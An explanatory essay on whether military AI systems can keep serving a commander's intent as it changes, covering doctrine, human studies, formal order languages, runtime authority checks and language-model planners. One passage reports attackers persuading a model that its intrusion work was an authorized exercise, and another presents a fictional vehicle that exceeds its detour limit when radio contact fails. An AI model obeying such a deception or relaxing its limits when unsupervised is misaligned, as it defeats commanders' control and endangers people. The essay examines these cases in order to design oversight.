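# Can military AI follow a commander's changing intent?

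## Commander's intent and how well people follow it

Commander's intent is the part of a military order in which the commander explains the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. It guides subordinates when the rest of the order no longer fits the circumstances. Subordinates who lose their route or radio contact can still act usefully if they know why they were sent that way. Armies have worked this way, on and off, since the nineteenth century, and they spend years training officers to do it.

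Armies now also use software that recommends plans and targets, and some weapons can choose a target after launch. These systems meet the same demand as a junior officer: serve the commander's purpose when the plan breaks, and go on serving it after the commander has changed it. Judging whether they can do so takes some idea of what intent consists of, and of how often trained people get it right. (Less often than one might hope.)

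### What goes into the statement

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes three parts of a commander's intent. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation and links the unit's work to the goals of the headquarters above it. Key tasks are what the force as a whole, rather than any particular unit, must do to succeed. The end state is the conditions that should hold afterward for the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians. All this should fit into a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Colonel Bernd Horn, writing on Canadian practice in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), also wants the commander to state how much risk is acceptable.

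Here is an invented order to an infantry company:

> Seize the north bridge by 0400. *Purpose:* get the brigade over the river before the enemy's reserve arrives at dawn. *Key tasks:* hold one crossing that can bear tanks and keep enemy fire off it. *End state:* the brigade is on the far bank, the crossing behind it is open, and the town is still standing. Use no artillery within 500 meters of the hospital.

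Suppose the enemy blows up the north bridge at 0200, making the company's task impossible. A company that knows only its task can do little except report failure and wait, whereas one that knows the purpose will look for another way across. If an old road bridge two miles south can carry a tank, the commander would want the company to take it, even though the order doesn't mention it.

Under U.S. Army doctrine, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to act on their own when their orders no longer apply. They should first try to reach the commander if there is time, and they should weigh the risk of losing coordination with neighboring units. If they are still in doubt, and the action falls within the intent, they should act. Telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how, is called mission command. Its supporters admit that it has limits. Horn doubts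 that inexperienced or poorly trained subordinates can manage it, and the U.S. Army wants tighter control over an air assault, where many units must land in the right order, than over a pursuit.

### Where the idea comes from

Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, and the officers who rebuilt it came to think that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, turned this idea into a method of command called *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, mission tactics). Moltke trusted no plan beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, because each big engagement created a new situation that someone on the spot had to deal with. A good order therefore named the main objective and left the tactics to the person on the spot. Moltke thought that commanders who kept intervening took over other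 people's work, spoiled it, and ended up with more than they could finish. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888.

*Mission Command*, by the defense scientist Keith Stewart (2009), retells a story that shows how far the Prussians took this. An officer who had made a tactical error said in his defense that he had followed his superior's order, which he had been trained to treat as the king's own. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major in the belief that he would know when not to obey. That is an odd quality to want in a machine, but a machine that keeps driving toward a bridge that no longer exists is no use either.

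The Prussian method relied on officers who knew each other and had trained together, and much intent is still never written down. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) uses a distinction from the Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann between explicit intent, which is the written paragraph, and implicit intent, which is everything the commander assumes and leaves out. Because implicit intent includes expectations, habits, and constraints too obvious to mention, two commanders could sign identical paragraphs and want quite different things.

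The psychologist Gary Klein reviewed 35 written intent statements from U.S. Army field exercises, and Stewart reports that only eight gave any information about the higher-level goals. More than a third of the content was detail about the plan, which appears elsewhere in the order. Klein suspected that the goals were missing partly because the exercises simulated no higher headquarters with goals of its own. Even so, a person or machine reading only those statements would usually have had to guess at the larger purpose.

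One old way to catch misunderstandings is to have the subordinate explain the order back to the commander. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Sherman replied six days later with the plan and restated its purpose in his own words, saying that Johnston must be kept too busy to send troops against anyone else. Grant could then check what Sherman had understood before the troops marched.

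### Four things that can change

"The situation changed" can mean at least four things in combat. The facts may change, or the priorities among goals, or the limits on force, or the purpose itself. The usual vehicle for passing on a change is a fragmentary order, a short order that follows the same five headings as the original (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) and fills in only what is different. At the river it might look like this:

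| What changes | At the bridge | Where the revised order carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The north bridge is down; the southern one stands | Situation, though the company may well have reported it first |
| Priorities | An intact crossing now matters more than being over by dawn | Execution: a reworded intent, or the key tasks in a new order of importance |
| Limits on force | No artillery on either bank while refugees are on the road | Execution: new rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom soldiers may use force |
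| Purpose | The brigade will stay on this side; the enemy must not get over | Mission and intent, both rewritten |

Stale intent is an instruction or purpose that the commander has changed or withdrawn but that somebody is still acting on. A company at a river can see that a bridge has fallen, but it needs a message to learn that headquarters has called off the crossing. If the radios fail, a resourceful company can spend the night adapting well to new facts while still pursuing a purpose the commander dropped at midnight.

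Changes of purpose are the rarest. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* treats purpose as the enduring part of a mission, which continues to guide people as their tasks change, though a commander may refine the intent as the situation becomes clearer. When the purpose does change, it can reverse the old task. The company that took a bridge to keep it open may now have to destroy it. A change of priorities is probably easier to miss, since every sentence of the old order can remain true. For example, the brigade may still want to cross by dawn but no longer be willing to lose the bridge to do so.

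Knowing the intent of the headquarters two levels up helps a little here. An officer who knows why the brigade wanted to cross can sometimes guess from events elsewhere that the reason no longer applies.

### Where the change has to reach

The machines in question are decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. At the river, a decision-support system might rank the crossings and propose targets on the far bank. An autonomous weapon might be a drone that circles over that bank and attacks any vehicle its software classes as a tank.

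If the commander tightens the limits on force at 0300, an officer who has heard about the change can reject a recommendation that ignores it, provided the officer notices the conflict. The drone is already in the air, and it will continue under the old limits unless it receives the new ones or someone calls it back.

People who write about such systems also distinguish a human *in* the loop, who must approve each action, from a human *on* the loop, who watches and can intervene. If that person does nothing, the attack goes ahead only if they are on the loop. A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, at least on paper. An autonomous weapon may have a human on the loop or, beyond radio range, nobody at all. Governments disagree about which of these arrangements amounts to "meaningful human control".

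Alignment, in its basic sense, is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the responsible people intend. It can therefore change during a battle even if the system does not. If the commander's intent changes at 0300, a drone that was perfectly aligned at 0259 can be misaligned at 0301.

### How well officers do

The best-known measurement of how well people follow intent comes from an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer who taught at West Point. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes it most fully. The commander and four company commanders from each of four active-duty battalions took part. The battalion commanders received a brigade order and, with their staffs, wrote their own orders from it, including intent statements. The 16 company commanders then wrote orders for their companies and briefed them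 back, much as they would before a real operation.

An investigator read all these orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, the unit could not carry out its specific mission, but the battalion commander's larger aim was still achievable. In the other, the unit finished its mission more easily than planned, and its commander had to choose the next step. In both cases, the battalion's statement of intent contained enough to guide the company commander's choice. The battalion commanders first described what they would expect their subordinates to do. The company commanders then faced the same surprises and reasoned aloud on video. Finally, the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched their intent, while former battalion commanders commented as neutral observers.

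Sixteen officers each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged 17 of them (53 percent) to be matches. Shattuck and Woods then examined those 17 more closely. In three, the company commander was right to stay put but did so only because of misreading the information. In three more, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander had counted it as a match because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 matches, or 34 percent of the episodes.

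The officers who matched first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before moving. Most of those who failed to match never mentioned the intent statement. One ordered a move that the unit had no time to complete, and a few would not act until they had more information. Some had reports about the enemy but did not factor them into their understanding of the battle, and some kept to the assigned mission while a nearby event put the battalion's aim at risk. Time under the same battalion commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

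The orders were partly at fault. The battalion commanders' intent statements often spelled out one method in detail. Shattuck and Woods argue that this is no help once something unforeseen makes the method unworkable, and that the statement should instead define a range of acceptable solutions. They also point out that subordinates apply the intent later and in a different context from the one in which the commander wrote it, a difficulty that no drafting can remove.

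The study covers only 32 episodes. Treating them as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 69 percent for the lenient count and about 20 to 52 percent for the strict one. The true uncertainty is wider, because the episodes came from just 16 people and the four judges marked only their own subordinates. The study is good evidence that mismatches were common in these four battalions, but it cannot establish a failure rate for the U.S. Army of the 1990s, let alone for officers in general.

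Stewart makes a different complaint, that the study scored the wrong thing. The battalion commanders compared each response with the solution they had in mind, but a response can differ from that solution and still serve the intent. The three "right lines" cases appear to have done so, and including them brings the count to 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Stewart also asks how many of the 15 episodes that the battalion commanders rejected were still within the intent, which the published account doesn't show.

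Stewart suspects that some armies treat intent as a boundary within which subordinates may choose, while others treat it as a pointer to one particular answer. Stewart cites a survey by A. D. Firth that asked 30 British and 30 American officers what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Of the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent, and the rest split about evenly between the task and its purpose. Stewart does not think the survey proves the point, and predicts only that if Shattuck's experiment were repeated in an army that treats intent as a boundary, solutions that failed in the original might pass.

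The complaint seems right, but some answers fail under any scoring, such as a move that the unit cannot finish before the enemy arrives. Commanders also have a decent reason to want predictable answers, since neighboring units must fit their own moves around those answers.

Nobody seems to have run that repeat, or any other direct one, but a handful of related experiments have used other measures. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (2007), Winner, Freeman and colleagues compared how commander and subordinates ranked the possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task. When missions changed unexpectedly, they agreed more if the intent statement had set out the values by which to rank actions than if it had prescribed preferences for specific actions. That fits Shattuck and Woods's point about paths. Orvis and colleagues had 166 soldiers in 49 teams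 talk through "what if" scenarios with their leaders, and after two hours the teams' shared understanding of intent had improved.

Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, tested headquarters staff in a joint exercise between Singapore and the United States with true-or-false statements about the situation and what the commander wanted. They scored how well people told the true statements from the false, on a scale where zero means guessing. One group had chat, email and face-to-face meetings, and averaged 1.35. A second group also had video conferencing, shared maps and shared documents, and averaged 0.49. The tools may not explain the difference, because the first group had far more experience of peace operations and a commander who assigned one officer to make sure everybody understood the intent. The two groups did not differ significantly in how sure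 they were of their answers.

A larger gap in the human baseline, and one directly relevant to machines, is that Shattuck's experiment did not measure how often officers keep up with a changing intent. The situation changed during the experiment, but no battalion commander reversed a priority, tightened a limit or dropped the purpose halfway through. The 53 percent and 34 percent figures therefore show how often officers applied a constant intent to a new situation.

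### What would count as following a change

A test for machines can borrow most of Shattuck's design and add a change to the order, which that design lacks. The tester gives the system an order and a situation and records what it recommends or does. The tester then revises one thing in the order (a priority, a limit or the purpose) and keeps the situation the same. The old plan must violate the revised order, since otherwise a system that ignored the revision would pass.

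The machine has followed the change if the commander who revised the intent judges that its next recommendation or action falls within the revision, even if it isn't the solution the commander had in mind. The machine must also apply the change to later steps that the revision didn't mention, and leave alone whatever the revision doesn't affect. For example, if the brigade is no longer crossing, the fuel trucks should not be on their way to the bridge, but the hospital is still off limits. Language models are AI systems that learn from text to read instructions and write answers. Tests that change their instructions partway through a task measure some of these abilities.

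Some revisions will arrive late, garbled or not at all. A system can't follow a revision it never received, so it has to be judged by what the commander would accept from a competent officer who hadn't received it either. That might mean pressing on, asking, or holding fire, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. The system's score means little without officers' scores on the same test to compare it with.

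## The case for writing intent into the machine before battle

A ship's missile defenses may have only seconds to fire, and an underwater drone can spend weeks out of contact. Nobody can approve each action such machines take. For human choices to govern them, people have to make most of those choices beforehand and write them into the software, including what the operation is for, which goals come first and what the machine must not do.

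The usual safeguard is a person at the end of the process who approves or vetoes each strike. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the U.S. National Defense University, argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that this person comes in too late. By then the software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving few options. Suppose that at the river a program has placed the brigade's guns where they can reach only one enemy position. An officer asked to approve or reject a strike on that position has little choice left. Requiring approval at every earlier step would restore the choice but lose the speed that made the software attractive. Annett and Giordano conclude that the commander's preferences should be in the software from the start.

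That is a good reason not to rely on final approval alone, but a commander could write instructions in advance and still require final approval. It is harder when nobody can give final approval, because the decision is too fast or the enemy is jamming the radio. The commander must then either write the instructions in advance or not use the machine.

### An order that software can parse

For most of the history of computing, programs could do little with prose. Sudnikovich and Pullen pointed out that the most critical information in command, including the commander's intent, often traveled as free text, which was too ambiguous for automated planning aids. As a remedy, they describe a battle management language, a formal language for orders in which each statement has only one meaning. The U.S. Army's simulation office began the work and published a standard in 1999. According to *Developing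 a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, it sorted the terms of military doctrine under who, what, when, where and why, and the developers were aiming at a "digitized commander's intent".

Here is the order to seize the north bridge, broken into entries in a simplified language of this kind. The labels T1 and T2 let one entry refer to another.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
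| Who | Battalion gives the order; A Company acts |
| What | T1: seize |
| Where | North bridge |
| When | Complete by 0400 |
| Why | To make T2 possible (T2: brigade crosses the river before dawn) |
| Key tasks | Hold one crossing that bears tanks; keep enemy fire off it |
| End state | Brigade on the far bank; crossing open; town standing |
| Limit | No artillery within 500 meters of the hospital |

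If a scout reports that the north bridge is down, a program that holds only the first four entries has no basis for choosing an alternative. With the "why" entry, it can look up T2, find that the brigade needs a crossing that bears tanks, and search its map for another one, which would lead it to the old road bridge to the south. The entry also makes a change of purpose easy to trace. If headquarters cancels T2, the program can flag every task that served T2, including those for the fuel trucks.

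A form also shows when something is missing. Most of the intent statements that Gary Klein reviewed left out the higher-level goals, and software that rejected any order with a blank "why" field might have caught many of these omissions.

Hieb and Schade (2007), in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, argued that a shared database of military terms was not expressive enough to carry a commander's goals. They based their grammar on Lexical Functional Grammar, a linguistic theory with two rules that suit orders well. Completeness requires an order to include everything its verb needs, so "seize" without an objective is an error, and coherence excludes anything the verb has no place for. *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2013) maps how intent, actions and effects relate, so that people and software can share one version of the intent. George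 Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* borrows from computer networking, where an operator states the desired result and software works out the configuration. The project aims to create several pathways to the same intent as conditions change.

A grammar can make two computers parse "town standing" the same way, but someone still has to decide how many houses can be ruined before the town no longer counts as standing. Supporters can fairly answer that the commander should decide that anyway, and that it is better to do so before the shelling starts.

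### Instructions for a period when nobody can intervene

Medicine has long used advance care directives to record which treatments patients would want if they later became unable to choose. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, which would similarly record decisions in advance for periods when an autonomous system is beyond human reach.

Most of the work happens before the mission. The commander, lawyers, engineers and people who know the operation work through likely situations in simulation. They slow the simulation down for a cyber defense that normally acts too fast for anyone to follow, and speed it up for an undersea patrol too slow to hold its supervisors' attention. They use the results to decide which conditions should trigger which actions, and in what order.

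Devitt's outline of the directive has nine parts. It describes the machine, its operating conditions, the missions the commander authorizes, and the governing law. It then sets out the commander's goals and appetite for risk, who is responsible for which behavior, the safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and which records to keep. During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the action chosen for the matching scenario. It provides its log when contact resumes.

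The planning has to cover inaction too. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position. A commander who has never thought about this will have decided by default, and writing a directive at least gives someone a chance to raise the question.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but much evidence suggests that they often make little difference to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can have a limited set of functions and won't change its mind about the agreement. Limiting the functions does help, since it leaves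 fewer situations to foresee. But a commander may have a change of mind in war, and a machine that follows the agreement is then acting on outdated intent. Devitt's procedure uses the lessons of one operation to improve the directive for the next, which doesn't help a commander whose purpose changes while the machine is still operating.

Devitt's less controversial examples are a robot that looks for trapped miners, a torpedo that must disable a ship, and a counter-cyber system. Devitt claims only that if an autonomous weapon is ever justified, somebody should have to write down the justification. Devitt does not promote any particular weapon.

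### The drone that flies home for new orders

Matthew Corbett, who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute, applies the idea to a small reconnaissance drone in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He is responding to a problem in Ukraine, where most small drones need a human pilot and jamming cuts the pilot off. Both armies have tried keeping the connection with fiber-optic cable trailed behind the drone. Corbett would rather give the drone a task it can carry out when it loses contact with its pilot.

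The example is fictional. It runs like this:

1. Before launch, the unit loads a ranked list of enemy systems to find and the areas where it expects to find them.
2. Jamming cuts the link, and the drone's software falls back on these preset key tasks.
3. The drone visits the areas in order. If satellite navigation fails too, it estimates its position from its own movement and a map that it builds of its surroundings.
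4. Object-detection software scans the video for anything on the list. If it finds a match, it calculates a grid coordinate.
5. The coordinate is useless until somebody receives it, so the drone flies back toward the place where it lost the link, and on toward its operator, until the radio works again.
6. The operator takes the report and sends the drone out with the same intent or a new version.

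This drone can cope with a lost link, lost satellite navigation and a target that turns up in the third area instead of the first. But it can't identify anything important that isn't on its list. If a column of enemy bridging trucks drove past, a human scout would report it at once, whereas the drone would keep looking for the listed targets. It also can't receive a new list while it is out of radio range. If the commander decides at 0300 to hunt for bridging trucks instead of rocket launchers, the drone will keep hunting for launchers until it is back in range.

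Flying home is the best part of the design because the drone can receive a new order there. Corbett describes the return only for a drone that has found something. A drone that has found nothing would also need a return time, which should depend on how soon the commander's intent is likely to change.

Stale intent also does fairly little damage here. The drone in the example doesn't fire at anything, and the people who receive its coordinates can apply the current rules of engagement before they shoot. But they have to allow for the delay. A drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour takes ten minutes to return from a launcher ten kilometers away, and the launcher can drive off in that time.

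Corbett considers key tasks the most important part of intent for a machine because they are the easiest part to turn into instructions. That is a sensible engineering reason, but a task can stay on the list after it stops serving its purpose. Suppose a company is told to hold one crossing so that the brigade can get over the river before the enemy's reserve arrives. If the reserve reaches the river at midnight, before the brigade has crossed, "hold one crossing" is still on the company's list. A drone with only the list would keep following it, whereas an officer would see that the plan needed rethinking.

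### Slow intent and fast reactions

Annett and Giordano propose something broader than a task list, which they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. In Breaking Defense, they explain it using mathematics from signal processing that treats a signal as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations.

They treat a system's behavior as a mixture of the same sort, A(f), in which f stands for how often a component changes. Commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives belong at the low frequencies. Quick responses to local conditions, such as swerving around an obstacle or taking a sudden opportunity, belong at the high ones. A weighting function, W(f), encodes the commander's priorities and acceptable risk, and it sets how strongly each component comes through. S(f) is the behavior that results. In its simplest form the relation would be

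S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

A drone with a weight of 1 at the slow end and 0.2 at the fast end would stick to its mission and mostly ignore local opportunities. Raising the fast-end weight to 0.8 would make it improvise more. The weights can vary with the situation, so a commander could allow more improvisation over open water than over a town. Annett and Giordano are also adding fuzzy logic, which works in degrees instead of yes and no, so that authority can shift gradually between person and machine.

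Letting the machine's freedom vary while its purpose stays fixed is an appealing idea, but frequency is an odd way to represent authority. A commander's purpose rarely changes, but when it does, it may change all at once. In signal processing, a sudden step contains both high and low frequencies, and a filter that suppresses the high ones turns the step into a slope. On a literal reading, a system built this way would gradually abandon a canceled river crossing when the commander wanted it to stop immediately.

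The commander could get around this by replacing the weights or the stored objectives. But SYNTHComm is a sketch of a possible system, and Annett and Giordano don't explain how to replace either one during a battle or how to measure a goal's frequency. They also use S(f) inconsistently, for the resulting behavior in their text and for "supervisory constraints" in the caption to their diagram.

### Checking each action before it happens

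A less ambitious approach, the runtime authority check, leaves the planning to other software and compares each proposed action with the permissions in force at that moment. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, wants the check outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware the model doesn't control. His reason is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and it then did most of the work of intruding on about thirty organizations. If an enemy can persuade a model to misbehave, a safeguard inside the same model may fail too.

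If the software on the drone circling over the far bank proposes to attack a vehicle, the check determines whether the commander has allowed that class of target in that area, whether the hospital is far enough away, and whether a person must approve. If approval is required and doesn't come within a set time, the drone aborts. Oktenli would let a system gather more sensor data or change position without asking, but would require a person's consent for a strike that risks irreversible harm. The system can therefore act, refer the decision to a person, hold or abort.

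Oktenli also sees a weakness in this kind of check. A check that looks at single actions will miss a sequence of a hundred small steps that are each permissible but together lead to something that isn't. Requiring a person's consent for the dangerous last step helps, but it brings back the problem that Annett and Giordano complain about, since the earlier steps may already have left that person little choice.

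In a later Modern War Institute article, Oktenli asks how a weapon should regain a permission it has lost. Suppose jamming degrades a weapon's position data, the software withdraws its permission to fire, and the jamming then pauses for a second. If one good reading restores the permission, an enemy can switch the weapon on and off by pulsing the jammer. Oktenli proposes that permissions shrink at once but return slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for a while, a second source has confirmed it, or an operator has renewed the permission. A thermostat similarly avoids rapid switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

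Oktenli would also tie each authorization to the evidence and the policy that justified it. If either changes before the weapon fires, the authorization lapses. This is probably the most useful feature in any of these schemes for a commander whose intent may change, because it lets software test for stale intent. *Boundary Crossing* illustrates this in a scenario with three coalition drones. New rules of engagement arrive 47 seconds before one drone detects a possible target near a jurisdictional boundary. The authorization check blocks the strike, locks the weapon and refers the matter to the mission commander, while the other two drones carry on. If jamming had stopped the new rules from arriving, the rules on board would have looked unchanged and the same check could have let the strike go ahead.

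An enemy who knows that jamming takes away a weapon's permissions has a strong reason to jam. Oktenli replies that a weapon can lose its permission to fire and keep its permissions to navigate, track and relay data, and that some targets might stay eligible if several independent sensors on board agree. That is a reasonable answer, but jamming still protects the targets that drop off the list, so a commander who accepts this trade will miss some good strikes in order to prevent bad ones.

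Simple permissions are also easier to revise over a bad radio link. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes that autonomous weapons follow the same weapons control statuses as human air-defense crews. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may also fire at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they haven't identified as friendly. A commander can restrict every weapon in the area with a two-word message, and is responsible for the status they choose.

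### Whether bounds are enough

If critics object that intent is too ambiguous to encode, defenders of all these methods can reply that the machine needs firm bounds and doesn't need to understand the whole intent. With a map and a distance calculation, it can keep artillery 500 meters from a hospital without understanding why people protect hospitals.

The reply is convincing for limits but less so for purpose, because limits can prevent a machine from doing something wrong without specifying the right thing to do. For example, a drone could obey every limit and still spend the night guarding a bridge that nobody needs.

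Bounds can also be wrong. If the hospital has moved its patients to a school across town, a check that works perfectly will protect an empty building. Human soldiers also get bad maps, but they sometimes notice the ambulances at the school. In response, defenders of written bounds can offer a record of who set the limit and what information they used. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) bases its approach to autonomous weapons on certification, authority, restriction and accountability, and people do much of that work before launch.

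The disagreement comes out most clearly in a story by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*. They share a title phrase with Devitt but mean something different by it. Devitt wants a detailed contract for foreseen situations, and they want commanders to treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command. Drawing on an earlier assessment, they answer "Yes and No" to whether the principle of commander's intent applies to machines. (Risk acceptance gets a plain "Yes", on the ground that machines can put numbers on risk.)

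In their fictional example, a commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed and notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle has entered a radio dead zone, so its message fails, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through, notes that the vehicle has exceeded its threshold to serve the larger intent, and approves.

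Hepworth and colleagues present this as what one would expect of a human team, and for a medic it probably is. But it should alarm anyone who relies on firm limits. The vehicle's software relaxed its limit on detours because the radio had failed, which is exactly when the limit has to hold. It is unclear what would stop the software from relaxing the limit around the hospital too.

The commander could instead mark some limits as absolute and add a rule for lost contact, such as "if you can't reach me, accept up to 10 percent". The vehicle would then take the same detour without exceeding any limit. This works for fallen trees and dead zones because people can anticipate them. How much of a battle anyone can foresee is a separate question with its own theory.

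### What people have built

Battle management languages have gotten furthest. In 2007 a NATO research group used one to connect Dutch, Norwegian and American command systems to simulations, and demonstrated the result at a training and simulation conference. The demonstration is good evidence that different computers can exchange formal orders, but not that a machine receiving an order would still serve the order's purpose once the order had failed.

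Runtime checks exist as research systems. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), a technical report from Georgetown University, specifies and evaluates software that computes a machine's authority as a value between 0 and 1. The inputs are operator quality, confidence in the context, threat in the environment and trust in the sensors. The formula multiplies its terms, so if trust in the sensors falls to zero, the machine's authority does too. No input measures whether the commander still wants the mission done, so a drone with a skilled operator and trusted sensors could score well while pursuing a purpose that headquarters had dropped.

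Oktenli (2026) reports 250 simulated runs of a drone version. The *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* combines hardware with the same kind of software, but its validation also relies on simulation. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a layer that checks every proposed action against rules of engagement, human authorization and geofences, but this is a manufacturer's account of its own approach, not test evidence.

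The other proposals have not been put into practice. Devitt offers advance control directives as a method for others to develop, Annett and Giordano report no test of SYNTHComm, and Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle is hypothetical. Corbett says that the technical capabilities for the reconnaissance drone exist but that no single military system combines them. That may overstate how much exists, since Corbett also reports little military work on turning written intent into tasks and none on combining satellite-free navigation with target detection.

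Pentagon testing rules already call for trials of autonomous systems under electronic attack. Oktenli wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions throughout the attack, to see whether they shrink on time and whether they return too early. Testers could easily add a changed order to such a trial and measure how long the old permission stayed in force. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement.

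## The case for machines that interpret orders in plain language

A written order covers only the situations its writer anticipated. When something else happens, a human subordinate can reread the order and consider what the commander would want now. Some developers want software to do much the same by taking the order as the commander wrote or spoke it, working out what it implies, and replanning when the situation or the order changes.

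### Why plain language suits a changing order

Commanders express a change of intent in ordinary sentences. "The brigade is staying on this side, so don't let the enemy over" takes a few seconds to say on a radio, and a company commander can start acting on it at once. Planning software takes longer to redirect. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) point out in *How a machine can understand the command intent* that somebody has to program the intent by hand, which takes valuable time. This work has to be repeated at every change, and until it is finished, the software plans for the old purpose.

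The problem is worse for software that learned to fight by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated battle repeatedly and keeps doing whatever earns points. The points represent the purpose, so a new purpose requires a new scoring system and more training. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) compares its planner with one such program, which fought 112,000 simulated battles to learn a single scenario. A language model receives the purpose as part of its input, so someone can reword it, run the model again and have a new plan in seconds.

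Language models also learn a good deal about towns, schools and hospitals from their training text. If a scout reports ambulances outside a school, a model might infer that the hospital has moved there and that the limit on artillery should move with it. The model could miss this, but a simple distance check has no way to infer it.

Human readers of orders don't set a high standard, either. In Shattuck's experiment, most of the officers who failed to match their commander's intent never mentioned the intent statement. Software can give the model that statement every time it plans, though the plan may still not reflect it.

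### Reading the order

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design that follows the steps officers already learn. The software analyzes the mission, develops several courses of action (candidate plans), tests them in a simulated battle, and recommends one. A language model does the first step by sorting the text of the order, along with the intent of the two headquarters above, into a handful of categories. Applied to the order at the river, the result might look like this:

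| Category | At the bridge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Specified task | Seize the north bridge by 0400 | The order |
| Purpose | Get the brigade over before the enemy's reserve arrives | The order |
| Constraint | No artillery within 500 meters of the hospital | The order |
| Implied task | Silence the enemy guns that cover the bridge | The model's inference |
| What gives way if the brigade can't both cross by dawn and spare the town | Unknown | Nobody has decided |

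Park and colleagues want more precision here than at any other stage, because a bad reading of the mission leads to bad plans. But some rows are much harder to fill in than others. Software can copy a specified task from the text, but an implied task isn't in the text, and Park and colleagues describe it as something the commander identifies by judgment. A model that fills in that row is doing what a good staff officer does, and the commander should be able to see that it has. The proposed design already draws observed enemy units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, and the same convention would also work for specified and implied tasks.

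The last row is the most dangerous because the usual form has no space for it. If an officer writes "cross by dawn, but keep the town standing", the software may record a purpose and an end state but omit the condition about the town.

Schadd and colleagues, at the Dutch research organization TNO, built a tool for this first step. It takes an intent statement in the commander's own words and uses the language and grammar to find the relevant information. It then shows the commander a visual representation of what it found. Finally, it turns the intent into a measure of effectiveness, a number that a computer can calculate for each simulated plan. A war game can then score plans against what this commander wants in this operation.

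They also devised a way to score a machine's understanding of intent and showed the results to platoon commanders from the 11th Airmobile Brigade, who were pleasantly surprised by the level of understanding and liked being able to check it. That is encouraging, since people like them would have to use the tool. But it is weaker evidence than Shattuck's, because his battalion commanders judged what subordinates did when something went wrong, and a machine can summarize an order well and still plan badly from it.

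Converting intent into a number also forces choices that the commander may never have made. Suppose the measure adds two points for each vehicle that crosses the river and subtracts one for each ruined house. The software will then ruin a house to get one more vehicle across, while ruining two would leave the score unchanged. Any formula that combines vehicles and houses has to set an exchange rate between them, though few commanders would put this one in an order.

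### Drafting plans and fighting them out

COA-GPT is the best-known public attempt at the whole cycle. Goecks and Waytowich, of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, built it on GPT-4 models that are now several generations old, so its scores are out of date, but the method is still instructive. They gave the model a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of every unit and extracts from military doctrine. The mission was to move 16 units over several bridges from the west bank of a river to the east bank, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

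For each plan, the model wrote a name, a short explanation of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. A command could send a unit to a point, fighting whatever it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Goecks and Waytowich had each version of the system write five plans and simulated each plan ten times in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

Even without human feedback, the text-only version beat the reinforcement learning programs on average. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. However, COA-GPT lost more units than the human or the other programs did. It was supposed to be good at replanning, but its units received one command at the start and kept to it, while the human and the other programs could give new commands throughout the battle. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this caused the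 higher losses.

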